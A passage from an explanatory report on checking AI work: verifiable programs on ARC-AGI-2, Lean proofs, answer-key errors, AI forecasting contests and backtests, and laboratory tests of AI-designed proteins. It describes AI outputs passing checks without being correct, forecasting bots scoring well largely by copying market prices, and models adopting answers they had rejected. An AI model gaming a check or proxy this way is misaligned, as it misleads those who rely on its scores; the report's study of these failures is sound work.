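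Catching an error also does no good if the system ignores the result of the check. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that on problems with logical constraints, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time.

### The price of demanding a checkable answer

A user can make checking easier by asking the AI for something a computer can test. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured what this costs on ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

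The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash try the puzzles in two ways. In one, it predicted the new grid directly. In the other, it wrote a program for the rule, which a computer could test on the example pairs before anyone trusted its answer. The model solved 93 puzzles by predicting grids and 68 with the best method that required a program.

The version without programs used slightly more calls to the model, 16.7 per puzzle compared with at most 16. This probably explains little of the gap, since most of the puzzles that account for it stayed unsolved with programs at every number of calls tested. Programs also took more calls to reach lower scores. Predicting each grid once took 1.4 calls per puzzle, and the program methods needed about four to seven times as many to match that score.

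The model found a program that reproduced every example for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but it solved at most 68. For at least 38 puzzles, then, it had a program that passed this check but didn't lead to a correct solution. Failing the check was a much more reliable sign than passing it, because a program that failed almost never gave the right answer.

Requiring the model to write programs also had benefits. Seven puzzles were solved only with a program. A computer could also recombine parts of the programs without further calls to the model, which solved about nine more puzzles than using the programs unchanged. Each program could be tested immediately, so the model could stop early. Stopping when two programs fitted the examples but gave different answers saved up to 38% of the calls, or 49% when combined with recombination. Stopping at the first program that fitted saved 73% of the calls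 but solved ten fewer puzzles.

### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check the whole argument instead of a few examples. A *proof checker* is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, and checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how long it is, or whether anyone understands it. If the proof passes, the formal statement it proves is true, unless the checker itself has a fault.

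People can skip the proof, but they still have to check that the formal statement and every definition it relies on match what was meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive", the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the checker would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a theorem is about all functions with a certain property, but a typing error in the definition means that no function has it. The theorem is then true only because it applies to no functions, and the checker will accept a proof of a few lines.

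Writing a formal proof used to take years. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years on one for the odd order theorem, whose original proof fills about 250 pages, according to *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013). In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. If 24 agents worked for all 11 days, the total was 264 agent-days, but the proof needed very little human labour.

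On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof had been formalized in Lean by the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Checking a proof like this now takes about a day, instead of the months that referees often need.

How much work remains for people depends on how hard the formal statement is to read. A mathematician can compare the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem with the original in minutes, because it uses only whole numbers. The statement is far harder to read in OpenAI's computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, released on October 26. The proof shows that the theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Stating this formally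 requires first defining what it means for a quantum theory to exist.

A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). The experts also found a fault that proof checkers don't test for: OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026).

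### The queue for human reviewers

Most mathematical papers still go to human reviewers, who also judge whether a result is new, important and clearly explained. AI has made such papers much easier to write. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. The public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* showed 1,665 in November 2026.

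If each paper gets three eight-hour reviews, the extra 865 papers add about 20,800 hours of reviewing, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Formal proofs would reduce the time spent looking for mistakes, but reviewers would still have to read the statements and judge their value.

The STOC 2027 program committee is concerned that AI now lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). In response, its experimental rules limit each person to five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

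These rules mainly add effort and risk to submitting. An author who understands the work can prepare a video in a few hours at most, but one who doesn't understand it risks public embarrassment. Ma argued that the effort of writing used to act as a filter, and the rules partly restore it. Submissions still doubled, although the rules might also have attracted some authors. Nobody can yet tell how many papers would have arrived without the rules.

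### When the answer key is wrong

People who write answer keys sometimes make mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave AI models 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of the 50, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the researchers later found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

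Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Suppose 6% of a key's answers are wrong, and the model and the key never make the same mistake. A model that is wrong half the time will disagree with the key on 53% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in about one in nine of those cases. A model that is wrong 2% of the time will disagree with the key on about 8% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in about three-quarters of those cases.

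Paying experts to check an answer key in advance reduces such errors but doesn't remove them. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems (5,097 reviews in total). OpenAI kept only 500 of the problems. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that faults remained, and that OpenAI later audited 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently.

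A faulty answer key can also favour the wrong model. Kim and colleagues found that 27 references labelled as fake in one part of their benchmark were real papers. An AI model had produced 23 of them when asked to invent plausible references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of the 27 as fake and Claude Opus 4.7 only 8, so the original key would have given Sonnet more credit for wrongly flagging real papers.

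Researchers usually look for errors in an answer key by checking the questions where the model's answer differs from it, because those cases are few and suspicious. Corrections found this way can only raise a model's score, since nobody rechecks the questions where the model and the key have the same wrong answer. To find those, researchers would have to recheck a random sample of the answers marked right. On problems like those in TheoPhysEval, rechecking ten such answers could take an expert up to about ten days.

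## Track records of long-range forecasts, and ways to score them early

To judge how far to trust a ten-year forecast, people can look at the forecaster's record on questions that resolve within months, look at how well people predicted past decades, or try to score the forecast before its outcome is known. Both AI and people now have short-range records, but almost all long-range records come from people.

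### How ForecastBench asks and scores

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest between AI systems and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A program generates half of each round's 500 questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called "market questions", come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast events.

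According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a new system gets a preliminary rank once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits its forecasts. After 50 days, it joins the main leaderboard, which also counts market questions.

The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 had resolved, according to an independent analysis by Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. Their score therefore covers only the questions that resolved soonest and leaves out more than a third of the 90.

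### The finding of parity

In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI. The gap between its accuracy and the superforecasters' had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first from an AI team to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

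A test that finds no clear difference between two forecasters doesn't prove they are equally good, since a small sample can hide a modest gap. The institute lists this among its caveats. The confidence intervals overlap substantially, and later resolutions may change the ranking. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty, which becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

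Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* puts more emphasis on the age of the human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are specific. It objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which improves accuracy. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike the problems its clients bring.

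### What copying the market price would score

Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's probability as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market probabilities it had seen. Dominus therefore calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the market's probability unchanged.

For each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score. A negative average means that the forecaster beat the market. The benchmark then converts the average into an index:

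index = 100 × (1 − √(market's average Brier score + forecaster's average difference))

On August 11, 2026, the market's average Brier score was 0.0769. Always answering 50% scores 50 on the index, and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
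| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Copying the market price achieves almost four-fifths of Cassi's improvement over always answering 50%. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison was slightly unfair because it used the price on the due date, ten days newer than the price available to the entries. But 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard also scored no higher than a copy of the older price would have.

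The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so copying those prices doesn't explain why they and Cassi scored nearly the same. But if a system copies prices, its high score is weaker evidence of how it would do on other questions. Few ten-year questions have an active market, and a system that does well by adjusting a good price may do badly without one.

The index also shifts over time. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the pool of questions had become harder for the market to predict.

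### Contests at Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between its professional forecasters and AI bots. The professionals' forecasts stay hidden from the bots. For the comparison, Metaculus combines ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

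In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.0 against the professionals, equivalent to giving an outcome a probability of 41% when the professionals gave it 50%. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25, equivalent to 49.4% against 50%. The professionals still led (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*), but a lead that small could easily be luck. In summer the gap fell to −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if most of them are worse.

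On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, estimated spending under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hundreds of people and bots entered, though the people were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

AI has also made forecasts much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. But the cup's questions resolved within four months, and a forecaster at Mantic told the newspaper that human judgement still has an advantage over periods of years. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test that claim properly.

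### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The best evidence on longer horizons comes from a side project of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that he had collected decades earlier. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated the chance of border changes or secessions in 40 cases. The last forecasts resolved in 2022.

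Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly but not too rarely. They left out countries such as Iceland, which anyone could predict would not build nuclear weapons. They counted people as experts if the subject was central to their professional work. The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" rows show the score from forecasting the same probability for every case, equal to the share of cases that eventually changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

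| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with time, partly because the events were more likely to happen over longer periods. Only 2% of the nuclear candidates changed status within 5 years, compared with 12% within 25, and forecasters can score well on rare events by answering "no". Comparing forecasts with the base rate partly corrects for this. Over 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was about half that of the base rate. On borders, forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's over 5 and 10 years, but only about 12% lower over 25.

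Experts forecast nuclear proliferation better than non-experts did. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. Experts did no better on border changes, giving 37% to those that happened, compared with 41% for the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of border changes. In 1997, one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea in 2006.

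The study shows that some forecasts can beat simple rules over 25 years, but it can't show how often. All the successful nuclear forecasts involved three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical tests treated forecasts for the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years as separate cases, although Pakistan's 1998 tests counted at all three horizons for the 1997 forecasts. Participants had to choose probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they picked easy questions in a calm period of history.

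They also extended the error curves beyond 25 years. The projected error on borders reaches that of always answering 50% soon after 50 years, while the nuclear experts would still beat that standard after 100. But the standard is very easy to beat when events are rare. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25, while predicting that no country would change its nuclear status gave an error of 0.12 over 25 years.

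### Why older predictions are hard to score

Many older long-range predictions exist, but few can add to this record. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser reports that he tried to learn from them and found little of value. Many are too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable.

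Precise forecasts can also be hard to check when the necessary data don't exist. A forecast made in 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned to check old forecasts found two sources of population figures, but neither covered 2000, and the two could be using different definitions of a city.

Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how well calibrated they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident, but overconfident if they were 90% confident. Their forecasts often can't be compared with a simple baseline either, such as extending the existing trend, so a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody had planned to check their answers.

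Most of these problems are easy to prevent when someone makes the forecast and hard or impossible to fix later. An AI system that produces ten-year forecasts could record a probability, an exact condition, the source that will settle the question and a simple trend forecast for comparison. These records don't shorten the wait, but they let someone score the forecast when the answer arrives.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

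The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed most of this advice. It ran from June to October 2022 and included 172 questions about dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, some with answers due by 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

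The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

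The superforecasters and the experts both expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. These four misses are closely related, so they are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four unrelated ones would be. Still, they suggest that expecting slow change, which works well on most questions, can fail badly when a trend speeds up.

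### Does short-range skill carry over?

If good short-range forecasters were also good long-range ones, a few months of results would be enough to choose whom to trust for the next decade. Tetlock and colleagues' results offer some support for a link between short-range and long-range accuracy, since the nuclear experts were ahead after 5 years and still ahead after 25, while the border experts were never ahead. But part of this link was automatic, because any country that became a nuclear power within 5 years also counted as having done so within 25. A stricter test would compare early results with events that happened only later and rank individuals instead of two groups.

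In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The most accurate participants didn't favour any particular view of the long-term risks, so following them would not settle the disagreement. This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, since nobody knows yet which long-range forecasts were right. Similarly, Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear experts and non-experts gave almost the same average chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat by 2097, at 40% and 42%.

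Rare events make forecasters harder to compare. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts' average Brier score over 10 and 25 years would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. The ranking therefore depends on a single event that may have been unlikely or narrowly avoided.

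Comparing forecasters reliably also takes many questions. Suppose many events each have a 10% chance of happening, like Norway joining the European Union in the earlier example. One forecaster correctly gives each of them 10%, and another gives each 1%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.0081 on average, and showing that difference reliably would take about 170 independent outcomes. Someone who makes ten such forecasts a year, each with a ten-year horizon, would need about 27 years to make them all and see the results. An AI can make 170 forecasts in an afternoon, but their outcomes are unlikely to be independent if they all cover the same decade.

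### Backtesting and leaks

*Backtesting* means scoring a forecaster on past events while withholding what happened afterwards. People can't choose to forget the past, but an AI system can start with no memory of earlier attempts and be given only old data. The training experiments described earlier used the same idea by replaying resolved events.

A backtest is reliable only to the extent that it keeps later information from the model. Suppose a model's true Brier score is 0.20, but the outcomes of one question in ten have leaked to it and it answers those perfectly. Its measured score will be 0.18, and no one could tell from the score alone that a leak had improved it. Later information can leak through training data and updated pages, as described earlier, and also through a search engine that ranks pages by what later became important.

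The choice of questions can also leak information about outcomes. Someone who writes questions for a backtest already knows what became news, so they are more likely to ask about a small bank if it later collapsed. A model could then do well by predicting disaster whenever a question names an obscure bank. Using questions written before the events avoids this problem.

Developers can also fool themselves by running a backtest repeatedly. The Hindustan Times notes that startups can rerun their bots on the same past questions as often as they like, changing the instructions or data each time. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions on 100 questions, and luck moves each version's average Brier score by about 0.01. The best-scoring version will then look about 0.019 better than average by luck alone. Developers can guard against this by setting some questions aside and using them only once.

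Even a backtest that keeps out later information may be weak evidence of forecasting skill. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep out later information. The system did as well as the market, but its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. The US central bank normally makes eight such decisions a year, so the test covered only about 14.

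The larger problem is that a current model's knowledge cutoff allows forecast horizons of only about a year. Longer horizons require a model that has never seen recent text.

### Models trained only on old text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) announced the release of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on English text from before 1931. The training data contains about 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Because the data ends in 1930, anyone can check the model's forecasts of later events by looking up what happened.

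The researchers gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising it found each one. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what came before, and the measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) ÷ length of the description in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter. If one 100-letter description has a surprise of 1.0 and another has 1.2, the model gives the second about a millionth of the probability of the first. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

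That pattern could mean that events become harder to predict for about three decades, after which the model has no predictive ability left. But the measure also depends on language. A description of a satellite launch contains names and words that hardly existed in 1930, so it would score as surprising even if the model had predicted space travel. The test also includes only events that happened, so a model that predicted every possible war would score well on the real ones and not be penalized for the others. A better test would have the model give probabilities for clearly defined questions, including many where the answer turned out to be no. Levine and colleagues present their result as an early attempt and plan more reliable tests.

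The old text also contains some newer information. Books and newspapers can be misdated, or can include an introduction and footnotes that an editor added decades later. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove such documents, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal. The released model can also give some details about the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. A long-range test would include questions about events like these.

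Later stages of training can also introduce recent information. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, the researchers used one modern Claude model to judge its answers and another to produce practice conversations. They found that modern software for reading scanned pages also tends to insert recent facts into old texts.

Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* describes one user's test in which talkie predicted that another world war would begin in 1936 and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. The first prediction looks impressive, but later text contaminated the training data, so nobody can tell whether the prediction came from foresight or from that text, such as a stray footnote.

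Even if no later text had leaked into its training data, Talkie's record would be only indirect evidence about what a leading model of 2026 can predict about 2036. Talkie does worse on standard tests than a model of the same design trained on modern web text, and the difference shrinks by only about half when the researchers leave out questions that make no sense for 1930. Its record would show how well a fairly weak model with poor scans and no internet can predict the twentieth century, which is useful for measuring how accuracy declines with time.

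### Checking forecasts for contradictions

Some forecasting mistakes are detectable before the outcome is known, because forecasts of related events have to be consistent. Suppose a model gives a 12% chance that Norway joins the European Union by the end of 2030 and a 6% chance that it joins by the end of 2036. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because joining by 2030 also counts as joining by 2036.

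These forecasts are certain to score worse than a consistent pair. The table compares them with a forecast of 9% on both questions. Each entry is the sum of the two squared errors, and lower is better.

| What happens | 12% and 6% | 9% and 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Norway doesn't join by 2036 | 0.0180 | 0.0162 |
| Norway joins between 2031 and 2036 | 0.8980 | 0.8362 |
| Norway joins by 2030 | 1.6580 | 1.6562 |

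Making the pair consistent improves its score in every case, but the improvement can be tiny, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Other checks depend on assumptions. If the chance of an event is f in each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% chance of nuclear war each year compounds to a 63.4% chance over a century, so a forecaster who gives 1% for every year and 10% for the century is being inconsistent. But 10% for the century is consistent with 1% for next year alone if the forecaster expects the danger to shrink.

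Tetlock and colleagues used this formula to calculate what each person's 5-year forecast implied for 10 and 25 years. People's actual forecasts for those periods differed from the implied ones by an average of 7 percentage points for nuclear weapons and 8 for borders, usually because they raised their estimates too little as the period grew. Tetlock and colleagues argue that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, citing the nuclear experts, who came closest to the formula. This evidence is thin, since expertise was not a statistically significant predictor of how closely people followed the formula.

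Consistency also becomes less informative once a model is trained for it, because a program can remove the contradictions from any set of forecasts without adding any knowledge of the world. The check is most useful on unadjusted forecasts, and it works better for finding careless forecasters than for ranking careful ones.

### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One response is to use other skilled forecasters' predictions as the proxy. In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers divide forecasters into separate groups and ask each person to predict another group's median forecast. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered.

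The method assumes the other group is competent and working hard. If so, the best way to predict its answer is to study the evidence and work out what a careful person would conclude. Keeping the groups apart matters because people who could talk might simply agree on a number.

The method fails when everyone expects the others to make the same mistake. Suppose organisers had used it for the Mathematical Olympiad question in 2022, and someone who privately believed the chance was 30% correctly guessed that the superforecasters would say 2.3%. Answering 2.3% would have earned a perfect score, while answering 30% would have brought a penalty of (0.30 − 0.023)², or about 0.08. Scored against the outcome three years later, the honest answer would have received a Brier score of 0.49 and the conforming one 0.95. Organisers can also ask for a person's own forecast separately, but the score does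 not reward that forecast, which is the one they most want.

A *self-resolving market* applies a similar idea to a sequence of forecasters. Each one sees the current probability and may change it. After each change, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the outcome, and earlier forecasters are paid for moving the probability closer to that forecast. If someone moves the probability from 20% to 30% and the last forecast is 40%, the squared distance to the last forecast falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the payment is proportional to the 0.03 reduction.

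Scoring forecasts against later ones, as self-resolving markets do, makes sense if later forecasts are usually better because they draw on everything that came before. Ordinary markets give some support for this over short periods. Across 3,175 resolved questions on ForecastBench, Dominus found that market prices had an average Brier score of 0.084, while prices ten days later averaged 0.077 (lower is better). But ordinary markets pay out on real events, which gives traders a reason to correct a price that everyone else accepts. In a self-resolving market, someone with good evidence for 30% loses money if later forecasters ignore it and the market closes at 10%.

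Shared errors are a particular risk with AI forecasters. Ten bots built on the same language model may agree because they were trained on the same text, in which case their agreement is hardly better evidence than one bot's forecast. Adding human forecasters and models from different companies helps, but it doesn't remove mistakes common to most people and most training data.

Researchers can find out how serious this is by applying an agreement score to old forecasts and comparing the scores with the outcomes. They could start with the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, and more of its questions will resolve in 2030. One of these is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%, so scoring superforecasters on their agreement with each other would have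 penalised any who sided with the experts.

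## Laboratory tests of AI-generated scientific results

Scientists can check whether a new protein works by making it and measuring it. This costs money but takes only days or weeks, whereas checking a ten-year forecast means waiting for events. Laboratory results can be wrong, however, and the questions that laboratory tests can answer quickly are often narrower than the ones people care about.

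### One protein from computer to result

RBX1 is part of an enzyme complex that marks other proteins in human cells for destruction. In the study by Shanehsazzadeh described earlier, Claude Mythos Preview spent 24 hours designing proteins to bind RBX1 and delivered 30 designs, ranked from most to least promising.

Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company, was one of the two laboratories that tested the designs. Adaptyv explains that its software first converts each amino-acid sequence into a DNA sequence that encodes it. Machines assemble the DNA, and robots mix it with ribosomes, enzymes, amino acids and an energy supply to produce the protein without living cells. This step, called expression, succeeded for about 95% of Claude's designs.

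To measure binding, the laboratory fixed each protein to a sensor and washed the target over it at five rising concentrations, for five minutes each. The signal shows how quickly the target sticks and comes off again, which gives the *dissociation constant*, or K_D. For simple one-to-one binding,

share of binding sites occupied = target concentration ÷ (target concentration + K_D)

A lower K_D means tighter binding. Claude's top-ranked design had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar, so a target concentration of 10 nanomolar would fill 72% of its binding sites. Shanehsazzadeh also had the laboratory remake the winning design from an open RBX1 design contest and measure it on the same plate. That design had a K_D of 45 nanomolar, so the same target concentration would fill only 18% of its binding sites.

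Two repeats of the measurement on Claude's design gave 4.1 and 3.7 nanomolar. The second laboratory, which attached RBX1 to one of its natural partners, got 8.4 and found that the design did not bind to an unrelated protein. The winning design measured 26 nanomolar in the original contest, so measurements of the same protein can vary by almost a factor of two between runs, which is far too little to explain the gap between the two designs.

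The target flowed over each sensor for only 25 minutes in total, so most of the wait for a result comes from other steps, such as making the DNA and the protein. Laboratories are now speeding up those steps.

### What a test costs

Adaptyv charges $119 to $215 per design and takes a few weeks. Competitors advertise faster results, though their figures are best cases. GenScript offers binding data on small proteins in as little as four days, or a fuller set of measurements in 7 to 10. Twist Bioscience makes antibody variants from $87.75 each and offers data on their properties in as few as eight business days.

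Designing a candidate costs far less than testing one. Naughton estimates that a run of 50,000 designs costs $3,000 to $6,000, or 6 to 12 cents each, and that testing the best 50 costs about $12,000, or $240 each. Contest organisers can't afford to test every design either. According to *Crowdsourced Protein Design*, entrants in a 2024 contest submitted over 1,800 designs against EGFR, a protein involved in cancer, and the organisers tested 601.

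What a laboratory spends to find one working design depends on the *hit rate*, the share of tested designs that bind:

laboratory cost per binder = price per test ÷ hit rate

Hit rates vary widely between targets. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 29 of 35 designs bound PD-L1, a protein that some tumours use to evade the immune system. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a harder target, GM2A, for which an earlier set of 30 designs had produced no binders. *Natural-Language-Guided Generator-Agnostic Shortlisting for Protein Binder Design* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several open contests. The table applies Adaptyv's lowest price to all of them.

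| Source of designs | Target | Binders ÷ designs tested | Laboratory cost per binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProteoCraft* | PD-L1 | 29 ÷ 35 (83%) | $144 |
| Claude | TREM2 | 72 ÷ 90 (80%) | $149 |
| Open contest | Nipah virus protein | 103 ÷ 1,030 (10%) | $1,190 |
| *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* | GM2A | 6 ÷ 90 (7%) | $1,785 |
| Open contest | RBX1 | 9 ÷ 321 (3%) | $4,244 |
| Claude | MBP | 0 ÷ 90 | No binder for $10,710 |

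The definition of a hit also varies. For GM2A, the laboratory classified nine designs as binders, but the study counted only the six with a K_D below 1,000 nanomolar. For a second target, *ProteoCraft* reports a hit rate of 44% (four out of nine), which excludes any designs the laboratory could not produce. A buyer who pays for every design needs a rate that includes them.

### Ranking before testing

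Testing a design costs much more than generating one, so designers use computed scores to choose which candidates to send for testing. Shanehsazzadeh pooled 41 of Claude's ranked lists and calculated the hit rate for the top of each list. The third column of the table gives the laboratory cost per binder at $119 per test. The last column adds the $10,000 computing budget Claude had when designing against a single target.

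| Designs tested from each list | Hit rate | Laboratory cost per binder | Cost per binder including $10,000 of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 49% | $243 | $20,651 |
| Top 5 | 44% | $270 | $4,816 |
| Top 10 | 39% | $305 | $2,869 |
| All 30 | 28% | $425 | $1,615 |

Testing only the best design yields the most binders per dollar of laboratory work, but it wastes most of an expensive search. After someone has spent $10,000 on computing, testing the other 29 designs costs little by comparison. When designs cost ten cents each, as Naughton's did, it makes more sense to generate many and test few. Someone who needs just one binder may care more about the chance of finding any. The top design was a binder in 20 of the 41 lists, and the top five included at least one in 27.

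Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing ten designs from candidates that laboratories had already tested. Across three recent contests, choosing ten at random from each would have yielded about 5 binders among the 30 picks. Choosing by the best single score, which came from a structure-prediction model called Protenix, yielded 15. At $119 per test, that lowers the laboratory cost per binder from about $715 to $238. Ranking rules that GPT-5.4 wrote to combine several scores did only slightly better, averaging 15.4 binders.

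A rule learned from past tests can also fail on a new target. Lee and colleagues trained a common type of statistical model on results for 11 other proteins. The model did well in the TREM2 contest but picked no binders for RBX1 or Nipah.

Scores are much better at ranking designs for one target than at predicting which targets will yield few binders. Claude's designs against MBP, a bacterial protein, and VEGF-A, a human growth factor, had nearly the same typical score, but none of the 90 MBP designs bound their target, while 54 of the 90 VEGF-A designs did. Among the designs that bound, scores were only weakly related to binding strength. Testing random samples, recommended in the section on theory as a way to correct a proxy, would also have exposed the MBP failure early.

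### From binding to function

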